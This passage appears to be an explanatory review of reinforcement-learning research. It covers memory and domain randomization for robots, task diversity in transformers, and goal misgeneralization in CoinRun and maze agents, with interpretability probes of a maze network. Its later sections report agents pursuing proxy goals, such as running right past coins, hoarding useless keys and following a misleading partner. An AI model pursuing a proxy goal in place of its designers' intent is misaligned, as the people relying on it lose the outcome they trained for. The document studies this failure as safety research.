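Memory helps here only because the best stride differs between the floors. If a long stride earned 0.7 points on the slippery floor, long strides would be best on both floors, and the robot could ignore friction without losing points.

The robot also has to act in a way that reveals which floor it is on. Short strides earn the same reward on both floors, so a robot that takes only short strides can't tell them apart. If the outcomes of long strides are less predictable, the robot needs to try several. For example, if long strides slip 10% of the time on the rough floor and 90% of the time on the slippery one, one slip raises the probability of a slippery floor from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. The robot only has to remember how many more of its long strides slipped than held.

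Changes in physics often show up quickly once a robot moves. *RoboAda* (2026) uses a robot model that predicts what the cameras should show after each short burst of actions. For changes such as different stiffness, outside forces or long delays, the model's prediction error separated altered episodes from normal ones with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heavier payloads scored only 0.78 to 0.83, because they have no effect until the robot has grasped the object.

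### How much can memory save?

Engineers who randomize physics in simulation found early on that memory helps. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variability in training and generalized better to a real robot. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, explain why. In their basic model, the simulator contains M environments with different physics, one of which matches the real world. Each episode takes place in one of them, and the agent isn't told which. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return, and that this policy can use everything the agent has seen and done during the episode. They then ask how far the policy falls short of the best possible one in the real environment over H steps. The gap grows no faster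 than

D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits the expected number of steps that the agent needs to get from any situation to any other. If episodes become a hundred times longer, the bound grows only about tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks to about a tenth. Without memory, the worst-case gap grows in proportion to H, as it does for the robot that always takes short strides.

The proof compares the trained policy with one that keeps learning about its environment as it acts, though it may never identify that environment for certain. Suppose this second policy loses at most C in each of the M environments. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one environment is at most M × C.

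The result is more useful for explaining why memory matters than for predicting performance. With D = 10 and M = 10, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound is smaller than the episode length H only when H exceeds 100,000 steps. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one situation, a policy can first work out which environment it is in and then act on that. The bound then grows only with powers of log H. When the physics varies continuously, as friction does, the guarantee also requires training to include environments close enough to the real one.

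The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. In the example above, if a slip ended the episode, trying a long stride would earn 100 points on one floor and 0 on the other, for an average of 50. Short strides earn 60, so the robot would do best to ignore the floor even if it had a perfect memory.

In practice, agents without memory do become cautious. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) explain in *RAPTOR* that when a situation would be dangerous for a weak drone, a policy without memory has to take the action that would save the weak drone, even if it is flying a powerful one. *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) found that when training covered a wider range of joint failures, four-legged robots without memory took smaller steps and touched the ground more often, even on the narrower range of tasks, but robots with memory did not. Sometimes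 caution isn't enough. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems that no fixed linear rule can stabilize using only the current state, though a rule that also uses recent history can.

### A robot hand that learns the size of its cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) looked for this kind of inference inside a network. They trained the network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers. The network had a recurrent layer of 1,024 units and was not given the cube's weight or friction, so it could adapt to them only through its memory.

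The researchers had previously chosen the randomization ranges by hand, which took a lot of tuning. Their new method, automatic domain randomization, widens the ranges as the agent improves. Training starts in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot. From time to time, the method picks one property, such as friction or cube size, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the other properties at random, and records how well the agent does. After enough tests, it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, the method moves that end of the range outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves that end inward.

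They measured the breadth of training over d properties as

(1/d) Σᵢ ln(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the ends of the range for property i. An increase of 1 makes the ranges about 2.7 times wider on average. The table shows results for a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A perfect run on the real hand is 50 successes in a row, and the averages come from 10 trials per policy.

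| Ranges | Breadth | Training time | Average successes on the real hand | Accuracy of a probe for block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | −0.35 at most | 13.8 days | 2.7 | – |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 0.6 days | 1.4 | 68% |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 4.4 days | 3.2 | 75% |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 13.8 days | 13.3 | 79% |
| Automatic, XL | 0.31 | Longer | 16.0 | 83% |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.39 | Longer | 32.0 | – |

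The hand-chosen ranges and the large automatic ones give the fairest comparison, because those two policies trained for the same time with the same settings except for the environments. The wider automatic ranges raised the average from 2.7 to 13.3. On the much harder Rubik's Cube, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials with a cube that had built-in sensors.

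To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained small networks to predict from the recurrent layer whether a property was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, accuracy was close to chance. With the Rubik's Cube policy, it then rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. The policy for turning a block encoded more about mass, perhaps because it tossed the block, while the Rubik's Cube policy turned the cube slowly and deliberately. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that each policy stores what matters for its task.

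A finer probe sorted the cube's size into eight equal bins. Its uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and leveled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins, compared with 3 bits for guessing. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much as it needs to act well. That may be right, but they trained this probe on activity from 4.8 seconds into each episode, so it may have missed information that the network stored later or in another form.

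The table also shows that the probe for block size was more accurate for policies with broader training. This is the most direct evidence that breadth can make a network represent a varying property more clearly. However, the policies with broader training had also trained for longer, and larger differences in size are easier to detect. A fair test would give every policy the same range of blocks and the same amount of training.

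### Does the hand use what it remembers?

The robot arms that Dai and colleagues trained with randomization also did worse when their memory was held constant, even though their physics never varied. Needing memory therefore doesn't prove that an agent infers physics. Akkaya and colleagues made a more specific case for such inference by testing three disturbances, each in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube over up to 50 times.

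In undisturbed trials, flips eventually took about 4 seconds on average, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. Wiping the memory after the tenth flip slowed the hand down again until it had readjusted. This slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of a trial, so part of the initial delay probably came from the cube's awkward starting position. Wiping the memory also erases everything else in it, such as information about the current grip.

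In the second test, the researchers left the memory intact and suddenly changed the physics. The hand slowed down and was more likely to fail than after losing its memory. Outdated information apparently hurt performance more than having no information, which suggests that the hand acts on what it has stored about the physics. The third test disabled a random joint. Failures jumped, then gradually declined, though the hand never did quite as well as in trials where a joint had been broken from the start.

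Together, these tests make it likely that the policy uses stored information about physics, but they don't show that it uses the size information the probes found. Activation patching between trials with large and small cubes could test that. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) comes close to such a test. Its robot updates an internal belief, a list of numbers, after each attempt to move an object. Beliefs formed on one door also worked on doors with a different shape but the same physics, so they must have held more than a record of one door's movements.

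### How much physics does an agent store?

Eschmann and colleagues found that a tiny network can infer physical properties of the drone it controls. They used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 policies, each for a simulated drone with different properties, and then trained one network to imitate them all. This network has 2,084 parameters and 16 memory units. A linear probe on those units explained about 95% of the variation in the drones' thrust-to-weight ratio, although the network was never trained to output it. The probe has too few parameters to have memorized the ratios of a thousand drones.

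The network flew ten different real drones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Some bobbed up and down, which Eschmann and colleagues reproduced in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suspect that the network relies on changes in velocity to estimate how strongly the drone responds to its commands. The network adapted only partly to a simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, above the training maximum of 5, flying it stably but with a substantial error in height.

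A drone's controller may need to know only the ratio of motor strength to weight, because a heavy drone with strong motors can respond in the same way as a light one with weak motors. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, tested this idea on a drone policy that summarizes recent experience in eight numbers. They trained one decoder to turn each summary into a single best estimate of 19 physical properties, and another to turn it into a range of physically different drones. They then gave the decoded properties to a standard controller and compared its motor commands with the policy's on recordings of real flights. On the fastest flight, the commands correlated at 0.72 when the properties came from the range of drones and at 0.08 when they came from the single estimate.

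This supports the view that a summary represents a family of drones that need similar control. The summary would then stay the same across drones within a family and differ between families. When the researchers hung a 100-gram weight off-center on the hovering drone, the summary changed abruptly. However, Zhang and colleagues included a training objective that rewarded reconstructing the physical properties, so the summary contains physical information partly by design.

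Inferring the dynamics from experience can work better than knowing the true physical values. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), a simulated walker scored 4,930 when it inferred the dynamics from its recent movements and 3,389 when it received the true values. Those values are fixed, so they can't show when a foot is slipping. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a robot with no added information about its dynamics carried an 8-kilogram load across a narrow beam 41.7% of the time. Success rose to 78.6% when it had the true values for its mass and balance, and to 91.7% when it instead had features that captured the dynamics without specifying physical values. Combining those features with estimates of the values raised success to 95.3%.

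### When does a network stop relying on tasks it has memorized?

An agent trained on a few floors with different friction could memorize each one and use its experience only to identify which floor it is on. With enough variety, it might instead learn a method that works for any friction. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found this kind of transition in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their network only predicts numbers, and its outputs don't affect what it sees next, so it is not an agent.

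Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and has to predict the next target. Training draws on a fixed pool of M tasks, with new examples every time. If the network knows the pool, its best estimate of the hidden weights is an average of the M memorized tasks,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

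in which tasks that fit the examples better count for more. Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The alternative is ridge regression, which computes the weights from the examples alone and works for any task:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the example inputs and y their targets.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the first formula and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward the second, ridge regression. The effect of adding training examples per task reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples made the network rely more on the memorized pool, while above it they brought the network closer to ridge regression. The first formula always gives the lowest possible training error, so the network generalized only because it did not fully optimize its training objective.

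The threshold varies with the model, its training and the tasks. It was only about 2,900 tasks for a smaller network, and Raventós and colleagues found that penalizing large weights lowered it, while adding layers or making tasks more complex raised it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several other settings. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that the effect of greater diversity depends on the kind of learner. In a model that learns its own features, it mainly improved performance on new tasks, but in a kernel learner, that improvement came with lower accuracy on the training tasks.

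Later work also shows that the threshold depends on when training stops. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on fewer than about 7,000 tasks first learned a general method and later replaced it with memorization. The time until memorization grew roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance quadrupled the time. A network trained on slightly too few tasks to reach the threshold could therefore seem to have generalized permanently if training stopped before it memorized them.

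The number of tasks also doesn't fully measure diversity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of tasks and the width of the region they covered, measured as an angle. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks from that region but failed outside it. They generalized beyond the region only when it spanned about 120 degrees, and this angle hardly changed with the complexity of the tasks or the depth of the network. The same is probably true of agents, since a robot trained on a million slightly different rough floors would learn little about ice.

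### A shortcut that is sometimes open

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, studied an agent that can see what varies but has to learn to use it. The agent starts in the lower part of a square arena and has to reach an invisible goal in the top right corner, at the end of a corridor. It can always enter the corridor by a long route. A pink section in the middle of the corridor wall disappears with probability p at the start of each episode, leaving a shortcut. The pink wall is therefore a landmark visible only when the shortcut is closed.

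The agent sees the distance and color of the walls along 12 lines of sight. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal within 200 steps. Its network's 64-unit recurrent layer feeds both the actor and the critic. Liu and Borisyuk trained separate agents with values of p from 0.1 to 0.8 and tested them at 36 points during training, each time with 50 open and 50 closed episodes.

All the agents quickly learned the long route. By the end of training, those with p ≥ 0.3 took the shortcut nearly every time it was open, and those with p = 0.1 took it about half the time. An agent with p = 0.1 gains little from learning the shortcut, because ignoring it makes only one episode in ten longer than necessary. Even so, these agents took open shortcuts at a rate far above 0.1, so how often a situation occurs in training doesn't directly determine how often an agent responds to it correctly.

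The researchers then mapped how active each unit in the recurrent layer was at each place in the arena. The maps became smooth and consistent early, while the agents were learning the long route, and changed little afterward. Shortcut use kept improving long after that, so a stable code for location was not enough to explain the improvement. Over training, fewer units responded to the goal's corner and more responded to the entrance of the long route.

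The code for the landmark developed differently. Liu and Borisyuk scored each unit by how much its map differed between closed and open episodes. Early in training, the average score fell in most agents, but it fell less in those that saw the pink wall more often. Later the order reversed, and agents with a high p, which saw the wall least often but learned the shortcut fastest, ended with the highest scores. Frequent exposure to the landmark protected its code early on, but using the landmark to choose a route strengthened the code more.

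This interpretation is plausible, but the score may also reflect differences in movement. An agent that takes the shortcut moves differently in open and closed episodes and so sees different things, which could make its maps differ even if its response to the pink wall stayed the same. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a clearer code for the landmark might make an agent better at using the shortcut.

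Liu and Borisyuk controlled for changes in behavior more carefully when they looked for representations of planned routes. They compared the layer's activity before the agent went through the shortcut with its activity before it entered the corridor by the long route. The difference between the two patterns grew during training, even when the researchers counted only episodes with an open shortcut. It also grew when every network received the observations from one fixed set of recorded movements, so changes in the agent's own behavior can't be the only explanation. The activity might still reflect the path so far, because an agent heading for the shortcut is already facing a different direction.

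Landmark-sensitive units contributed more than other units to the difference between routes, even in open episodes, when the pink wall was absent. The agent therefore encodes the landmark and the route, but nobody has tested whether it uses them, because the researchers did not switch off any units. Some of the information may serve only the critic, which needs the distance to the goal. Switching off the landmark-sensitive units and counting how often the agent still took an open shortcut would help settle the question.

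## Why can an agent trained on thousands of levels still pursue the wrong goal?

Training on many layouts taught CoinRun agents to get past obstacles in new levels, but it did not teach them to pursue the coin in particular, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Reaching the end is a proxy goal. It requires nearly the same behavior in training as the intended goal of getting the coin, but different behavior outside training.

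### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. They saw the same behavior in the published agent from "Understanding RL Vision", although it had trained about ten times as long and its network had a recognizable coin feature.

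Agents sometimes get the coin by accident, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, up and to the right, and down and to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance in so many levels, but it may not mean the agent was looking for coins, because an agent that survives longer will also pass more coins. At least some of the missed coins were within reach, since another agent from the same group, which first practiced on levels with moved coins and received a single hint about which of two possible goals was the right one, got 71.70%.

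In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and almost 100 million training levels. Their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned nearly the same reward. This is better evidence than the score alone, because an agent steering toward coins would have done worse without seeing them.

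Even "get to the end" may overstate what these agents learned. In a later version of their study, Koch and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Its behavior fits "move right" better than "go to the wall." Ordinary levels could not have revealed the difference because their end wall is solid.

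The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted runs where the agent died or got stuck separately from runs where it reached the end without the coin. Agents trained with 2% random placement reached the end without the coin about a third as often as those trained with none, and higher percentages reduced this failure further. But the agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because chasing a coin around a level is harder than running right.

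In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. Those levels did something that the other 98,000 could not.

### Layout variety builds skill

Varied layouts are one condition for goal misgeneralization, because they give the agent skills that still work when the goal has moved. An agent that had only memorized its levels would probably fall into a pit or get stuck on a new one, without seeming to pursue any goal. Koch and colleagues add two other conditions: some proxy must roughly track the reward in training, and it must stop doing so in the test. They consider the first two conditions easy to meet, since almost every realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

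Lacking skill and having the wrong goal create different safety risks. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but a skilled agent with the wrong goal can steer toward outcomes as bad as its abilities allow.

Calling the end of the level the agent's "goal" doesn't imply that its network contains a description of that goal. Koch and colleagues use the word when treating the agent as if it pursued something helps to predict its behavior. In the later version of their study, they made this measurable for paths through a 20 × 20 grid. For each path τ, they computed its probability under a mixture of agents, each of which mostly heads for some square, and under a mixture of devices, which only react to the type of square directly in front of them. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is

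p(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

Paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved scored 0.9999, the same as paths that led to the correct position. Paths that wandered at random because the starting point had moved scored only 0.07. The method therefore distinguished the two kinds of failure in this test. But the researchers generated these paths to match each kind of behavior instead of recording them from trained networks. They also note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

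Koch and colleagues suggest that when several goals fit the training levels equally well, training is more likely to settle on a proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal, brings reward more often along the way, or is easier to detect. In CoinRun, moving right is about as simple as a policy can be, whereas going to the coin requires finding it on the screen. The explanation is plausible for this game, but their experiments did not vary the three properties separately.

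### Cheese, gems and keys

The same researchers built three more tests from Procgen games. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The walls differed from maze to maze, but in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the less often the agents went to the corner and missed the cheese.

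In the second maze, the goal during training was a yellow gem that could appear anywhere, so its position was no longer a clue. Each test maze contained a red gem and a yellow object of another shape, and the agent went for the yellow object in 89% of 102 cases. Training had varied the goal's position as widely as the maze allowed, and the agent had learned to search for an object. But color and shape had never varied separately, so training had not determined which one the agent would pursue.

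It is less clear that this agent made a mistake, because the training reward was equally consistent with "collect yellow things" and "collect gems." The choice was wrong only if the designer meant gems. The experiment shows that this network and training method produced an agent that followed color over shape, but the result might differ for other colors and shapes.

In the third test, the agent had to pick up keys and use them to open chests. Opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward, but picking up a key gave none. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and was nearly always worth fetching. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying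 to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

This proxy differs from the corner of the maze because collecting keys is a necessary step toward the reward. The agent seems to have learned to value collecting keys beyond the point where they are useful. Koch and colleagues point out that an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so keys may be easier to learn from.

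Shah and colleagues found a similar problem without changing the contents of the levels. Their agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were worthless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

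The short-episode agent collected some apples in training and was never rewarded for picking up a shield. This information distinguished the two goals, but using it would hardly have improved the agent's score. The agent's behavior in the test also fell between the two goals. It collected more shields than the 200-step agent, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

### Mild variety can be frequent

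Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could lie in their version of CoinRun. Agents that trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The researchers describe the variety needed as mild. They averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds.

The coin moved only a short distance, but it moved often. Its position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a range from 80% to 100% allows three positions. If these are equally common, the coin lies short of the end in two thirds of the training levels. In the earlier experiment, the coin could be anywhere but moved in only a small share of the levels. Both kinds of training worked, so moving the coin a little in many levels can have a similar effect to moving it a long way in a few.

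The success of the 20% range also suggests that the agents did not just learn a new list of places to look. Once running to the end often missed the coin, going to the visible coin was apparently easier to learn than a more complicated rule about where coins tend to lie. The same may not happen with other goals, which may be harder to recognize than a coin that looks the same everywhere and is always visible when the character gets near it.

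Adding the right variety is easy once somebody knows which property to vary. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned a wrong goal without anyone intending it to. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner that knew the correct order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the partner even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

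The order of the spheres changed in every training episode, but the partner's reliability stayed the same. The obvious remedy is to train with a wider range of partners. Shah and colleagues note that it is harder to anticipate every property that stays fixed in training and might change later.

### When following the proxy costs almost nothing

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of these examples. It classifies each level by comparing the best policies for the proxy goal with those for the intended goal.

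A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. An ordinary CoinRun level is close to this, since the quickest safe way to the end is also the quickest safe way to the coin. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than C. For example, suppose the cheese in a maze is away from the corner, and the proxy goal rewards only the first visit to the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and then comes back for the cheese is optimal for the proxy goal, but so is a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there. The level counts as distinguishing because the mouse that stays never gets the cheese.

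Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, when the agent is in use. The dangerous case is a small α and a large β. The returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is the tolerance of training, which means that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The theorem is that if

α ≤ ε,

then some policy is good enough for training to stop there and yet optimal for the proxy goal in every level. In use, its average intended return falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

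The proof is short. Take a policy that always pursues the proxy goal and, in each distinguishing level, does so in one of the ways that lose more than C. On the non-distinguishing levels, it is optimal for the intended goal and loses nothing. On the others, it can lose at most 1 per level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. If its average loss on those levels is L, its average loss over the whole of training is

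αL ≤ α ≤ ε,

which is within the tolerance. In use, the same policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so it loses more than βC on average.

Suppose α is 1%, so that 100 of 10,000 training levels are distinguishing, and that a perfect policy would earn 1 in every level. A policy that always follows the proxy earns 1 in 9,900 levels and, at worst, 0 in the other 100, for an average of 0.99. Training can end with this policy if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible return. If 95% of levels are distinguishing once the agent is in use, the same policy's average return falls to 0.05.

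A shortfall of 0.01 is easy to overlook in an average score. Cobbe and colleagues' deeper CoinRun agents still failed nearly 2% of levels after training on an unlimited supply of them, mostly for reasons unrelated to the coin's position, which never changed. If moving the coin had caused them to fail another 1% of levels, the difference would not have stood out.

The condition α ≤ ε covers the worst case, in which the proxy policy earns no reward in distinguishing levels. The proxy often does better than that. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right picks up many displaced coins by accident, so L might be nearer 0.4 than 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, this policy would be acceptable for α up to 2.5%. Training therefore needs more distinguishing levels to rule out a proxy that often succeeds by accident.

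A larger α doesn't rule out every unwanted policy either. If α is 10% and the tolerance is 1%, a policy that earns nothing in distinguishing levels loses too much. But a policy that pursues the intended goal in nine tenths of those levels and the proxy in the rest loses only 1%, which is within the tolerance. Its failures could all occur in one kind of level, such as mazes with the cheese in a particular area.

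When α is zero, perfect optimization doesn't help, because the proxy policy loses nothing in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training setting. If a training method can return any capable agent that is optimal in those settings, it might return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

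The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. Some policies within the tolerance pursue the intended goal, and the proof doesn't establish which policy training will find. That depends on the network, the training algorithm and how easy each goal is to learn. An agent trained with α = 0 could still learn the intended goal.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the maze and key games on a 13 × 13 grid. They trained agents by domain randomization, varying α from 0.001% to 10% and including 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested them on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The last column gives the share at which the agents mostly stopped pursuing the proxy goal.

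| Environment | Proxy goal | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

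The agents that scored poorly in the test did so mostly because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. They did well on ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner, collected the dish or carried more keys than they could use.

These thresholds correspond to many levels. The agents in the cheese games trained for 200 million steps, with 256 new levels in each batch of 32,768 steps, so they saw roughly 1.6 million levels. With α at 1%, about 16,000 of those had the cheese placed at random, but the agents in the corner game still favored the corner. Their preference apparently depended on how much such levels contributed to training compared with all the others, rather than on whether the agents had seen thousands of them.

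Under the theorem, the threshold can differ between environments, so a threshold of 10% is consistent with the CoinRun result, where 2% was enough to prevent most of the failures. The tolerance ε depends on how well a particular network learns a particular task, and a proxy can be easier or harder to learn than the intended goal. The 2% in CoinRun was also the smallest nonzero share that Koch and colleagues tried, so their result doesn't show where the threshold lies in that game. It also doesn't show that 2% would be enough in another game. In the dish game, about 1% was enough.

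The games also differ in how easily an agent can discover the intended goal. A character that runs right through a CoinRun level often hits a displaced coin by accident and gets the reward, so training can reinforce reaching the coin. A mouse on its way to one corner of a maze will usually miss cheese elsewhere. This might help explain why the corner game needed more distinguishing levels, but nobody has tested it directly.

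There is direct evidence that the way the agent perceives the proxy affects the threshold. In the dish game, the agent's input consisted of several grids of zeros and ones, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese had one grid, while the dish had six identical ones. The extra copies added no information but made the dish more prominent in the input. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish only one grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding copies made the agents much more likely to go for the dish. The levels, goals and reward stayed the same, so α alone can't determine which goal an agent learns.

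Longer training should reduce ε and so help somewhat, and it did. In the dish game with α at 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. Those methods look for levels where the agent does badly, as measured by regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return.

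In another variation on the corner game, only a minority of training levels were distinguishing levels, and these placed the cheese within a limited region around the corner. Agents trained with domain randomization did poorly when the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of that region. In the earlier maze experiment, by contrast, every training level could have the cheese anywhere in the region. Widening the range of positions seems to help much less when the agent rarely encounters the added positions.

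The change from one goal to the other was sometimes gradual. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese in 122 different places, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels generally found the cheese in more places, but some still failed in certain places. An average score over random positions can hide these failures, much as the average training score can hide which goal the agent learned.

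Researchers designed the environments in all these experiments to make a wrong goal possible, so the results provide little evidence of how often agents learn wrong goals in ordinary training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about most of their own examples. They suggest varying the properties that stay fixed in training, one by one, and counting how many of the changes expose a wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, many of them with several stages, and tests each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The aim is to predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue in a new environment.

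## Does an agent that pursues the wrong goal still represent the right one?

When the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, its network may have contained no record of where the cheese was, or it may have encoded the cheese's position accurately and favored the corner anyway. The behavior looks the same in both cases, but an engineer might redirect an agent that encodes the position by adjusting its network's activity, while an agent that doesn't would need more training. Researchers have found fairly good evidence that a maze agent's network encodes the goal even though the agent often doesn't pursue it. For CoinRun, one group has argued that the network doesn't encode the goal at all.

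### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained 15 maze networks for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the later version of the study by Koch and colleagues. During network n's training, the cheese was on a random open square among the n × n squares at the top right of the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internals of the n = 5 network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). That network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and each image it receives shows the whole maze.

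About halfway through this network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the screen, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, they then ran the network on one maze, overwrote the 11 channels with activity from another maze, and checked whether the most probable action changed at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The policy therefore uses the cheese position that these channels encode. The channels also seem to carry some other information, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese position was the same.

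A second measure gives weaker support. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square. Swapping in the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%, while swapping them in from a random maze changed the probabilities by 1.26%. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. So most of the swap's effect had nothing to do with where the cheese was. But this average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, so the decision-square result is probably more informative.

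The most striking experiment changed a single number. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the map that corresponds to a chosen square. The mouse often headed for that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and computed, for each target square,

P = [ π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}) ]^{1/t},

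where a₀ to a_{t−1} are the t moves on the shortest path from the start. P is a typical probability of making the right move at each step. On 13 × 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even if every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a deviation less than 3% of the time, though it could wander and still arrive.

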